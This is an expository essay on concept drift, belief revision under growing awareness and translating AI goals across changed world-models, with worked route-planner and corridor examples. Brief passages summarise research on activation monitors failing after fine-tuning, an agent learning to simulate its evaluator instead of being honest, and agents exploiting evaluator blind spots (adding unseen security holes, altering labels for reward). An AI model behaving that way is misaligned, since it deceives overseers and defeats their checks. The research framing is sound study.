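Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, most of which changed halfway through. DDM, which tracks errors, raised an alarm in 80% of the runs where nothing changed. D3, which compares inputs, missed every change in the rule connecting inputs to labels. Oda's own method compares a recent batch of examples with an older one. If Z records which batch an example came from, then

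I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The term I(Z; X) is large if the inputs alone give away the batch, which indicates virtual drift. I(Z; Y | X) is what the label adds once the inputs are known, and it is exactly zero if P(Y | X) has not changed.

This method raised no false alarms in 40 runs, detected all 30 changes and identified the type of drift correctly each time. It needed 500 to 1,650 examples, whereas a rival method, WATCH, detected the sharpest changes within about 50. It also returns a third result, "incomparable", if the batches barely overlap. For example, if all the old journeys were in the city centre and all the new ones are in the suburbs, no calculation can show whether riders still mean the same thing by "safe".

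If a concept has a written definition, engineers can compare versions of the text, but they will miss a change in how people use the word if nobody updates the definition. Fokkens and colleagues point out that a new version can also correct an old mistake rather than record a change in the world, so they want each definition to state when and where it applies.

### Judging the same cases again

None of these methods shows whether the cycle tracks changed or the word's meaning did. To find out, the planner's engineers could keep videos of last year's rides and ask today's riders to judge them. The tracks in the videos haven't changed, so if riders now reject rides they used to call safe, their standard has probably changed.

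In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the same texts repeatedly, changing only the definition in the prompt. The definitions came from published research on six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Some answers would differ even if the meaning of the definition stayed the same, so as a control they reworded some definitions without changing their requirements.

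Depending on the concept and the model, switching to a competing definition changed between 2.9% and 61% of the labels on average, and rewording a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. The switch always had the larger effect, by a factor of 1.8 to 7. One pair of definitions came from a real revision by the Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects data on American protests and changed its definition of a protest between 2021 and 2024. With the newer definition, the share of texts that the models counted as protests was 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points lower. A researcher who switched definitions partway through a study could therefore report a false decline in protests.

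The 61%, which came from Claude Sonnet 5 and the concept of fake news, needs a different explanation. Some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the outlet that published a claim, but the texts were single-sentence claims without those facts. For five of the six fake-news prompts, the model gave the same label to at least 98.8% of the texts, and the definitions mostly determined which label that was. No rewording would help, because the texts would still lack the facts about the outlet.

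### What retraining restores

The standard response to drift is to retrain the system on recent examples. In Oda's experiments, retraining after real drift raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one set of streams and from 87% to 92% on another. After virtual drift, it used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

These figures measure agreement with the new labels, which may no longer record what people want. For example, the 2024 definition of a protest excludes labour strikes. A classifier retrained on labels that follow it could be very accurate and still be useless to someone who wants to track industrial unrest. Its accuracy score would not reflect this problem, because the test labels would also exclude strikes.

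Retraining is the right repair if the system still has the necessary information but in a different form. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect things such as personal data or harmful requests. Duan trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the updated models, for a total of 2,520 combinations.

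The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Compressing a model's weights lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, lowered it by that much in 43–54% of cases. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases across all the updates.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still distinguished personal data from other text but represented the difference differently. Duan also realigned the activations without new labels, which repaired all 111 failures that needed repair in a follow-up test. The planner's engineers can't do the same for "safe", because d and r never contained information about electric bikes.

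### Words that language models redefine or fail to redefine

A language model can also keep using a word's ordinary meaning after someone has redefined the word. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model given only the reporting clause wrongly answered that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that wasn't on the list.

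Researchers tested how models handle redefined words, using invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44% of questions about redefined common words incorrectly, compared with 25% for made-up words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra's error rates were 37%, 13% and 4%. Redefining a familiar word is therefore riskier than making up a new one, which is an argument against reusing an old name for a new concept.

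Asking DeepSeek the same question again helped little. For 41% of its errors across all the invented-vocabulary questions, it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. On the redefined words, its stated confidence identified wrong answers no better than chance. Supplying the definition raised its overall accuracy from 70% to 97%, while an explanation it wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%.

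Meanings may also change as agents talk to one another. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, studied eight weeks of posts on MoltBook, a forum whose members are all AI agents. They represented each word by the words that appeared around it and measured how much this representation changed from week to week. The average change was 0.226 on MoltBook and 0.120 on Reddit. For example, the word "crustafarian", meaning a follower of a religion the agents had founded, spread to more than 80 communities but later appeared among words for mainstream religions. Lin and colleagues suggest that meanings don't settle because conversations on the forum never update the underlying models.

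The evidence for that explanation is weak. The eight weeks were MoltBook's entire history. A human forum in its early weeks scored 0.461, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rapid growth, and MoltBook's score may have a similar cause. A second AI platform scored 0.135, only slightly above Reddit.

Testing particular words is more useful. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two agents see the same events and each judge whether a term applies. The test counts contradictions and certifies the term if there is 95% confidence that the true rate of contradiction is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, even a term on which the agents never disagree needs 52 comparisons. Regular retesting catches later changes in meaning. In a simulation, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6% when one agent began using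 a term differently, and fell back to about 2% after retesting led to the term's removal.

They also tried this on two versions of a small language model they had trained to moderate content differently. Only two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Removing the other four reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%, but it left a gap in the vocabulary because the agents could no longer use "harmful" or "escalate" for decisions on which they had to agree.

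Schoenegger and colleagues propose restoring a removed term by having one agent adopt the other's meaning, preferring the meaning of the agent that has given more definite verdicts. This makes sense if the difference is an accident, but if people need both meanings, it discards one of them.

### When one word has to become two

Everyday words that become insults usually keep their old meaning. "Snowflake", for example, is still a weather term. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) selected 19 such words from 21,263 entries in lists of abusive language. The 19 words have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones.

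A content filter that checks only whether a post contains "snowflake" has to treat insults and weather reports alike. To tell them apart, it needs a separate entry for each sense and access to the surrounding text. Even that may not be enough, since some writers are deliberately ambiguous so they can deny the insult.

The route planner has the same problem if riders disagree about the crowded cycle tracks. Commuters still call them safe, meaning free of cars. Parents riding with children call them unsafe because of the electric bikes. Two 3,300-metre routes entirely on cycle tracks, one crowded with electric bikes and the other empty, have the same d and r, so they fail the same-description test and no reweighting can separate them.

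Suppose 80% of the ratings for crowded tracks come from commuters. After retraining, the planner predicts "safe" for these tracks, which matches 80% of the ratings but is wrong for every parent. If more commuters sign up and supply 95% of the ratings, measured accuracy rises to 95%, but the prediction is still wrong for every parent.

The engineers could add a feature e, the number of metres on tracks with many fast electric bikes. The planner could then distinguish the two routes, but riders would still give contradictory answers about whether the crowded one is "safe". The engineers also have to split the term, for example into "away from cars" and "away from fast bikes", and ask riders about each. The old feature r supplies the data for the first term, and e for the second.

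A split isn't always necessary. If *all* riders had started to count electric bikes as a danger, the engineers could have kept one term, updated its definition and added e. They need two terms because some people want one condition without the other.

They also have to decide what to do with the old ratings. A "safe" rating from before the electric bikes arrived is still reasonable evidence that a route is away from cars, but it isn't evidence about fast bikes today. A "not safe" rating from afterwards could refer to cars or fast bikes, so the planner should keep it unchanged and ask the rider when it matters, as with the note about a rider who dislikes roads.

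## Beliefs and preferences after a new concept is added

An agent that gains a new concept already has beliefs and preferences formed without that concept. It has to fit the new possibility into them and may have to revise some. Economists and philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider possibilities one had not considered before.

Suppose a cyclist new to Amsterdam can take a direct route or a detour. The cyclist expects the main cause of delay on the direct route to be either traffic lights (probability 0.6) or delivery vans (0.4). The ride takes 10 minutes if it is the lights and 15 if it is the vans, an average of 12. The detour always takes 14, so the cyclist prefers the direct route. Then a neighbour mentions that the direct route crosses a bridge that sometimes opens for boats.

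### Why ordinary updating does not apply

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalisation. After an agent learns A, its new probability for B should be its old probability for B given A, or P(A and B)/P(A). If the cyclist learns that there are no vans today, the probability of traffic lights rises from 0.6 to 1. The rule removes possibilities and shares their probability among the rest. It can't give any probability to a bridge opening, which was never on the cyclist's list. Listing it at probability zero wouldn't help, because conditionalising can't raise a probability of zero.

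The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory for this case. In their model, a state specifies what would result from every available act. If each of the two routes could get the cyclist to work on time or late, there are four states. The list can then grow in two ways:

- *A new consequence adds states.* If the cyclist realises that a ride could also end in having to turn back, there are nine states, the original four and five new ones. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck or for reaching India but not for finding a new continent.
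- *A new act splits states.* If the cyclist discovers a third route, there are eight states, because each of the original four divides according to whether the third route would be on time. For example, people knew about electricity and explosions long before they knew that a nuclear chain reaction could produce them.

Philosophers call the first expansion and the second refinement. Karni and Vierø also consider discoveries that leave the list unchanged but show that a state thought impossible is possible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, not realising that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever.

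### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's rule is that the probabilities of old possibilities keep the same ratio to one another. If π₀ gives the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterwards, then for any two old events E and F with positive probability,

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F).

If the cyclist gives the bridge opening a probability of 0.2, traffic lights and vans share the remaining 0.8. Traffic lights get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and vans get 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so their ratio is still 3 to 2. If the cyclist then learns that the bridge will stay shut to boats today, ordinary conditionalisation returns the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

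A refinement doesn't change the old probabilities. If the cyclist realises that a van might block either the cycle track or the road, the 0.4 for vans might divide into 0.3 for the cycle track and 0.1 for the road, while traffic lights stay at 0.6.

The rule is a probabilistic counterpart to the conservative extension in logic, which leaves conclusions in the old vocabulary unchanged. But the rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply an agent's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the cyclist still has to find the number, perhaps by asking the neighbour how often the bridge opens.

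In the theory, the rule follows from assumptions about preferences. Two of these connect the agent's choices before and after it discovers a new consequence. The first is that the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences as before. If the cyclist preferred a ride sure to take 14 minutes to an even chance of 10 or 20 minutes, the cyclist should still prefer it after learning about the bridges. The second is that if two acts have the same results as each other in all the new states, the agent should rank them as it did when it knew only the old states.

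The direct route and the detour do not have the same result when the bridge opens, so the cyclist's preference between them can change. If an opening makes the direct ride last w minutes, its average is

0.48 × 10 + 0.32 × 15 + 0.2w = 9.6 + 0.2w.

This is less than the detour's 14 minutes only if w is below 22. If w is 20 minutes, the cyclist should stay with the direct route, and if it is 30, the detour is better. Both choices are consistent with the theory because it does not determine the value of a new consequence.

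### When the old ratio should change

The states in Karni and Vierø's model are mutually exclusive, and the model specifies whether a discovery adds states or splits existing ones. The philosopher Richard Bradley defended a more general rule that applies to any propositions an agent already considers. Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) gives two examples that challenge Bradley's rule.

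In one example, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, "the singer is a tenant" also gets 0.5. You then realize there may be another tenant. If the probabilities of "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must keep their ratio of 1 to 1, the probability that the singer is the other tenant must be zero, and you can never take that possibility seriously.

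The other example is a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so "tails" and "lion" both get 0.5. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The two examples have the same structure, but sensible people would respond differently. Here are possible answers if the new possibility gets 0.2:

| Example | Before | After | Ratio that should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
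| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | Heads to tails |

Learning about engravings shouldn't make anyone think tails is more likely, but learning of another tenant should make it more likely that the singer is a tenant. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both cases, because the starting probabilities are exactly parallel.

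Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe a different problem, in which the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late. You give an affair a probability of 0.8 and a warm friendship 0.2. Someone then suggests that the two are planning your surprise party, and you give that 0.5. The probability of an affair falls to 0.4. The probability of friendship rises to 0.6, because it includes the party's 0.5 and half of the earlier 0.2. An affair was four times as likely as friendship and is now less likely, and the change is not irrational.

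A weaker rule still works in this example. If you set the party aside, the remaining 0.4 and 0.1 are in the old ratio of 4 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson call this condition Awareness Rigidity. They leave open whether it always holds for expansions, but they argue that it fails for some refinements. Suppose a cinema is showing a foreign-language film that you think is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the language could be simple or difficult. You think the owner would probably choose something simple, and you associate simple language with thrillers. If you give simple language a probability of 0.8, and expect thrillers to make up 70% of simple films and 30% of difficult ones, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The ratio of thriller to comedy has therefore changed, even though the old possibilities were only divided more finely.

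#### Replies to the counterexamples

Defenders of the rule could say that you should have expected a thriller all along and have only corrected some careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the inference relies on the difficulty of the language, so you couldn't have made it without thinking about that.

Another defence divides the change into two steps. First your awareness grows while the ratios stay fixed, and then you learn something in the ordinary way and the ratios change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a model in which an agent can follow reverse Bayesianism and still end up with different ratios because it also received evidence. The defence works well if the neighbour mentions bridges while pointing at an approaching barge. It is less convincing for the cinema, because you have no new evidence about the owner or the film. Steele and Stefánsson reject the defence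 for that reason, calling the second step an odd, spontaneous kind of learning.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old states, as when a new idea shows an old one to be impossible. In the cinema example, however, both genres remain possible.

Mahtani's own solution is that people have attitudes to possibilities they aren't consciously considering. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. Their attitudes differed before either of them thought of another tenant, so this difference can help explain how their beliefs change. But Mahtani doesn't extend the explanation to radically new concepts, where it is hard to see what the earlier attitude could have been.

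Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that Mahtani's cases combine two tasks. An agent must first revise its set of possibilities and then extend its beliefs to the new set. In the flat case, the old 0.5 belongs to Bob, while in the coin case it belongs to tails and not to the lion. Once these matches are settled, keeping the ratios fixed gives the right answer in both cases. This seems the best reply to Mahtani, though choosing the match takes knowledge of flats and coins that the probabilities do not contain. The reply also doesn't help with the cinema case, where it is already obvious which old possibilities match which new ones.

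Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines what an agent must hold fixed when its awareness grows, but that the relative probabilities of two old possibilities should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing them. This makes reverse Bayesianism a reasonable default, though an agent should first ask whether the discovery favours one old possibility over another. There may be no better rule yet. Pettigrew observed in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) that epistemologists have many arguments for how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

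Who suggests the new possibility also matters. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal who offers terms to an agent without knowing the agent's costs, and who may not have thought of some possible costs. The agent can mention them, but may do so strategically. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of agent that the principal cannot rule out after the disclosure.

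### Suspecting that the list is incomplete

The cyclist might have suspected from the start that something besides lights and vans could cause a delay, and so included a catch-all, a possibility that stands for whatever is missing from the list. Say they gave lights a probability of 0.48, vans 0.32 and "something else" 0.2. When they learn about bridges, they only need to split the 0.2, perhaps into 0.15 for a bridge opening and 0.05 for anything still unknown.

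De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth is refinement, so orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a complete catch-all makes sense to the person using it. To understand "everything I have left out", the cyclist would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities, which the cyclist lacks. They accept that people can have beliefs about something as vague as "some other delay", but not that rationality requires everyone to have them.

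An agent has to assign a probability to a catch-all, and past surprises are one guide. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that bases this probability on the agent's experience of missing things before. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers an agent that samples objects and knows it may find new kinds. When it finds one, the relative probabilities of the familiar kinds stay the same. The agent can also revise its expectation of novelty after drawing a familiar object. Someone who has ridden the direct route 200 times without an unexpected delay should therefore assign a lower probability to "something else" than someone on a first ride.

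People roughly assign a utility to something they can't describe whenever they avoid a new medicine because it might have unknown side effects, and their choices put limits on that utility. Suppose the cyclist gives "something else" on the direct route a probability of 0.2 and thinks the detour will take 14 minutes whatever happens. If the cyclist takes the detour to save time, then by the earlier calculation they must expect the direct ride to take more than 22 minutes if the unknown delay occurs. This caution is compatible with maximising expected utility, even though the direct route is faster on average across the delays the cyclist can name.

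The calculation can also show that an agent is being too cautious. If the probability is only 0.01, the detour is justified only if the unknown delay would make the ride last more than 212 minutes. A catch-all supports caution only if the unknown is likely to be worse for one option than for the others. Equally bad surprises on the detour would cancel out those on the ride, and some surprises are good. The case for caution is stronger when earlier surprises of the same kind were mostly harmful, or when the choice is hard to reverse, because the agent then can't use what it later discovers.

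*Open-minded updatelessness*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this problem to AI agents that commit to a plan in advance. A very capable AI system might commit itself before it has thought of something important, such as a bargaining partner's idea of fairness. An "open-minded" system could revise its plan when its awareness grows, but others might then exploit it by choosing which possibilities to bring to its attention. The post defines one condition for a plan to be optimal in advance and another for it to be unexploitable, and shows that no agent can satisfy both in every problem with growing awareness.

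### What follows for a new requirement

When the route planner's owners add *Opening*, the theory gives them a reason to keep the old comparisons. If every bridge on two routes is open to cyclists, the planner can still rank those routes by −(d + 2r). This assumes the old possibilities are still recognisable in the new model, which may not be true if engineers replace the whole model.

The theory doesn't determine how much a closed barrier matters. On Monday, the route over bridge b scores 700 points more than the alternative, so the planner will avoid the bridge only if the penalty for a closed barrier is more than 700 points, the equivalent of 700 extra metres. Penalties of 500 and 5,000 agree equally well with every old comparison, but with a penalty of 500 the planner would still send cyclists to the barrier. The owners have to choose the penalty or learn it from riders.

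The engineers should also check how they chose the old numbers. Suppose they set the weight on r at 0.6 because riders split evenly between the two routes. After adding *Opening* to the vocabulary, they may find that riders took the road route only when the bridge was about to open. In that case 0.6 is too low, because the engineers mistook a dislike of waiting for a tolerance of traffic.

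## Translating a goal when the model of the world is replaced

If engineers replace the route planner's whole model, the new one may contain none of the old states. The engineers then need a rule that scores every new state using only what they decided about the old ones.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed such a rule in the 2011 paper that named ontological crises. It applies to models with a finite number of states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one. A table A gives the probability of each reading given the new state.

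The agent has an old model O₀ and a new model O₁, with the same actions and sensor readings. Its goal is a utility function U on the old states. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states and not just one counterpart. The utility of a new state t is then an average,

U₁(t) = Σ φ(s | t) U(s),

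where the sum runs over the old states s. In other words, the new utility function is U composed with φ. If t corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a worthless one with probability 0.3, its utility is 7.

De Blanc imagines programmers writing the goal for one model they understand. Before anyone turned the agent on, a program would translate that goal into every model the agent might adopt.

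The map should meet three conditions:

1. It depends on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labelled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels, it matches each state with its counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, it nearly does so.

Condition 2 is a special case of condition 3, which matters because two good models of the same world should resemble each other. On its own, condition 2 would have little use, since nobody needs to switch to an identical model.

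De Blanc measures the fit with a version of bisimulation in which each model can simulate the other. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the action there and translates the outcome back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be close to the new model's own. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

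De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution p and an approximation q is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero if they agree and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. Let D be the sum of these divergences over the columns of two tables. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

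where both sums run over the actions x. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions of the tables incompatible. The version here follows the paper's prose.)

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

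A hill-climbing program started with random maps and kept making small changes that improved the fit. The second column below shows the map φ from the best of ten runs. The other columns show the result of applying φ to two goals, each worth 1 on the desired old square and 0 elsewhere.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Old goal: right end | Old goal: third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
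| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The paper's goal, standing at the right end, carries over exactly. The goal of standing on the third square is less clear. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the new corridor those are different squares. The map gives full value to the fourth square and about half to the third, so the agent would stand on the fourth, one step from the right end. The programmers might have meant that, but nothing in the old goal shows that they did.

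De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new third square returns to itself only 28% of the time. Predictions in the middle are also poor. A step right from the new second square leads to the third, but predicting it through the old model gives the third square a probability of only 0.28 and the fourth 0.72. Some error is unavoidable, because crossing four squares takes three steps and crossing five takes four. The right-end goal survives because the ends are easy to recognise, even though the translation is inaccurate elsewhere.

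### Limits of the method

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. The corridor's two maps have 40 entries between them, but the maps between two models with a million states each would have two trillion. The hill-climbing program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, although better maps exist. Two agents that started from different random maps could therefore end up with different goals. De Blanc leaves open what to do if the sensors or actions change, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states vary continuously.

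Readers raised other objections in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought that looking for specific algorithms was premature while so many philosophical problems remained. Another complained that the paper never explains its use of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry affects the result because the divergence is infinite when a map rules out a move that can happen, but very small when it gives a small probability to a move that never happens. The criterion therefore favours maps that spread probability over more moves.

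A more basic problem is that the method uses structure alone, and two states can behave alike but differ in value. Suppose a switch toggles a lamp in a closed room that the agent can't see into. The lamp's states are "on" and "off" in the old model, and X and Y in the new one. Matching "on" with X fits perfectly, and so does matching it with Y. An agent that wants the lamp on could therefore adopt either map, and one of them would make it keep the lamp off. More computing power would not help, because both maps already have the best possible score.

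Reinforcement learning has a stricter kind of map. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a homomorphism between two decision problems as a map that preserves rewards as well as the effects of actions, and proves that the best achievable values then carry over exactly. Such a map would distinguish "on" from "off". But finding one requires rewards for both models' states, and the agent is still trying to work out the new model's rewards. A version in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) maps state-action pairs, so it might suit an agent whose actions have changed too.

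### Goals defined over percepts

A goal defined over an agent's percepts (the readings it receives) needs no translation when the model changes, just as AIXI's reward needs none. In the corridor, such a goal might be to see the right-end signal as often as possible. De Blanc's objection that a signal is only a proxy applies here too, because an agent able to hold a picture of the right end in front of its camera could satisfy the goal from any square.

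Defining the goal in terms of percepts doesn't remove the ambiguity about the third square either. The second and third old squares look the same, so a goal for the third has to refer to a history of readings and moves. "Two steps right after seeing the left end" and "one step left after seeing the right end" lead to the same square in the old corridor but to different squares in the new one. The agent never has a crisis, but its behaviour depends on which wording the programmer happened to use.

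Later papers support de Blanc's objection for rewards that come from a person's judgment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

If the evaluator makes mistakes, the feedback may not determine the goal. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example in which an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The scores are compatible with any value for security holes, including a positive one, so an agent could learn to add them. Scoring a fifth piece with a hole that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, but only if the designers know what the evaluator believed about each piece.

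### Changes of granularity and changes of context

De Blanc looks for one procedure to handle every change of model. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that the problem is several problems of different difficulty.

Some replacements are changes of granularity, in which the new model describes the same surroundings in more or less detail. A goal is easiest to translate across such a change when *bridge laws* connect concepts in one model to concepts in the other. For example, the molecular theory of heat connects temperature to the motion of molecules. A machine told to make diamonds could similarly translate its goal from a model of atoms into one of protons and electrons, because a carbon atom is an atom with six protons.

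Bridge laws can also connect lists of features. Lang and Forré define a *linear ontology translation* as a linear function that turns the new features of every course of events into the old ones. If the planner's new model records metres on cycle tracks (c), quiet roads (q) and busy roads (b), the old features are d = c + q + b and r = q + b. The old utility function −(d + 2r) then becomes −(c + 3q + 3b). This translation loses no information about the old goal, but it has to give quiet and busy roads the same weight because the old goal did not distinguish them.

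Translation is harder when a concept in one model corresponds to many things in the other. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Different patterns of brain activity can all be pain, and different combinations of genes can all produce blue eyes. De Blanc's map can represent this, since it can send any number of new states to one old state, but finding them all is difficult. As Pärnpuu points out, an agent that knows of only one gene for eye colour may not realise that others exist.

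The hardest granularity changes in the thesis are those between sets of concepts that are *incommensurable*, a term associated with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. On this view, "mass" in Newton's physics and "mass" in Einstein's are not logically related, although both theories explain the motion of planets well. Pärnpuu concludes that an agent would have to understand both theories to translate a goal from one to the other. This may depend on the goal. Both theories predict positions, so a goal about where a planet should be can be translated even if a goal about mass cannot.

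In a change of context, the model comes to cover more or less of the agent's surroundings at the same level of detail. Pärnpuu adapts de Blanc's corridor into a four-by-four grid in which the agent can move only along the second row. The agent then learns that the first row has a fifth square. "The right end" could now mean the end of the agent's own row or the fifth square, which it can never reach. A more practical example is an agent that drives people to work to help a city's economy and then learns astronomy. The benefit of one journey is almost zero compared with the universe, so the agent might stop driving people. In this case, the builders would want it to ignore the wider context.

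Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could decide whether to take in a new context by running simulations to see which model gives its goal a higher success rate. But a model can make a goal look easier by leaving out obstacles. Judging the concept *Opening* by the planner's existing score has the same flaw.

The thesis also reproduces a 2011 ranking by the researcher Stuart Armstrong of how dangerous a crisis's possible effects on an agent's utility function would be. Armstrong saw no danger if the world became incomprehensible to the agent, presumably because the agent could then do little. He thought the most dangerous effect would be a lot of noise added to the utility function, because people would find it hard to detect.

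### Keeping several extensions of a goal

Armstrong's later approach does not assume that a goal has only one correct translation. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes *model splintering* as the breakdown of the concepts a goal is built on, and *concept extrapolation* as the task of extending those concepts to the new situation. Unlike Pärnpuu, he puts all such changes on one continuum. It ranges from the question of whether a repainted car is still a car to changes such as defining human beings in terms of quantum fields, an example from *concept extrapolation key posts*.

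Some concepts have one obvious successor. Relativity changed the concept of energy somewhat, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Other concepts have several successors. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

Suppose an AI gets its reward from images labelled "happy" or "sad", and every happy image shows a smiling face with the word "happy" written on it. The AI then gains the ability to change the writing, so it can produce an unsmiling face with the word "happy". The old data fits a reward for smiles and a reward for the word equally well. Armstrong wants the AI to notice this ambiguity, generate both candidate rewards and find out which one people mean.

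In principle there could be hundreds of candidates, because each curve of the mouth or of a letter is a feature that fits the data. Armstrong proposes using new, unlabelled images to see which features vary independently. If smiles and words vary independently but the parts of a smile always appear together, only two candidates matter. In the corridor, an agent using this approach would treat "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" as separate candidates and ask about them.

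#### What researchers have tested

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach in a video game. The player starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agents received no reward.

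The agent used a proprietary program called ACE. It first collected images from 50 test levels and compared them with the training data to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each and picked the coin, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then practised on the test levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version got no answer from a person and maximised the average of the two candidates.

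| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent version, without the person's answer | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, with the person's answer | 71.70% |

The standard agent often ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for it. This is good evidence that ACE found the intended reward, at least in this game. It is weaker evidence about how much the reward helped, because only the ACE agent had practised on the test levels. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Aligned AI, which developed ACE, also took part in the test.

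Designers who know in advance which features will stop occurring together have a simpler remedy, which is to vary those features separately during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced this test, found that the failure became rarer as more training levels had the coin in a random place. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) doesn't require designers to know which cases distinguish the goals, but it assumes a reliable reward in those cases once training reaches them. After the model of the world is replaced, there may be no such reward, because nobody has yet decided how to score the new states.

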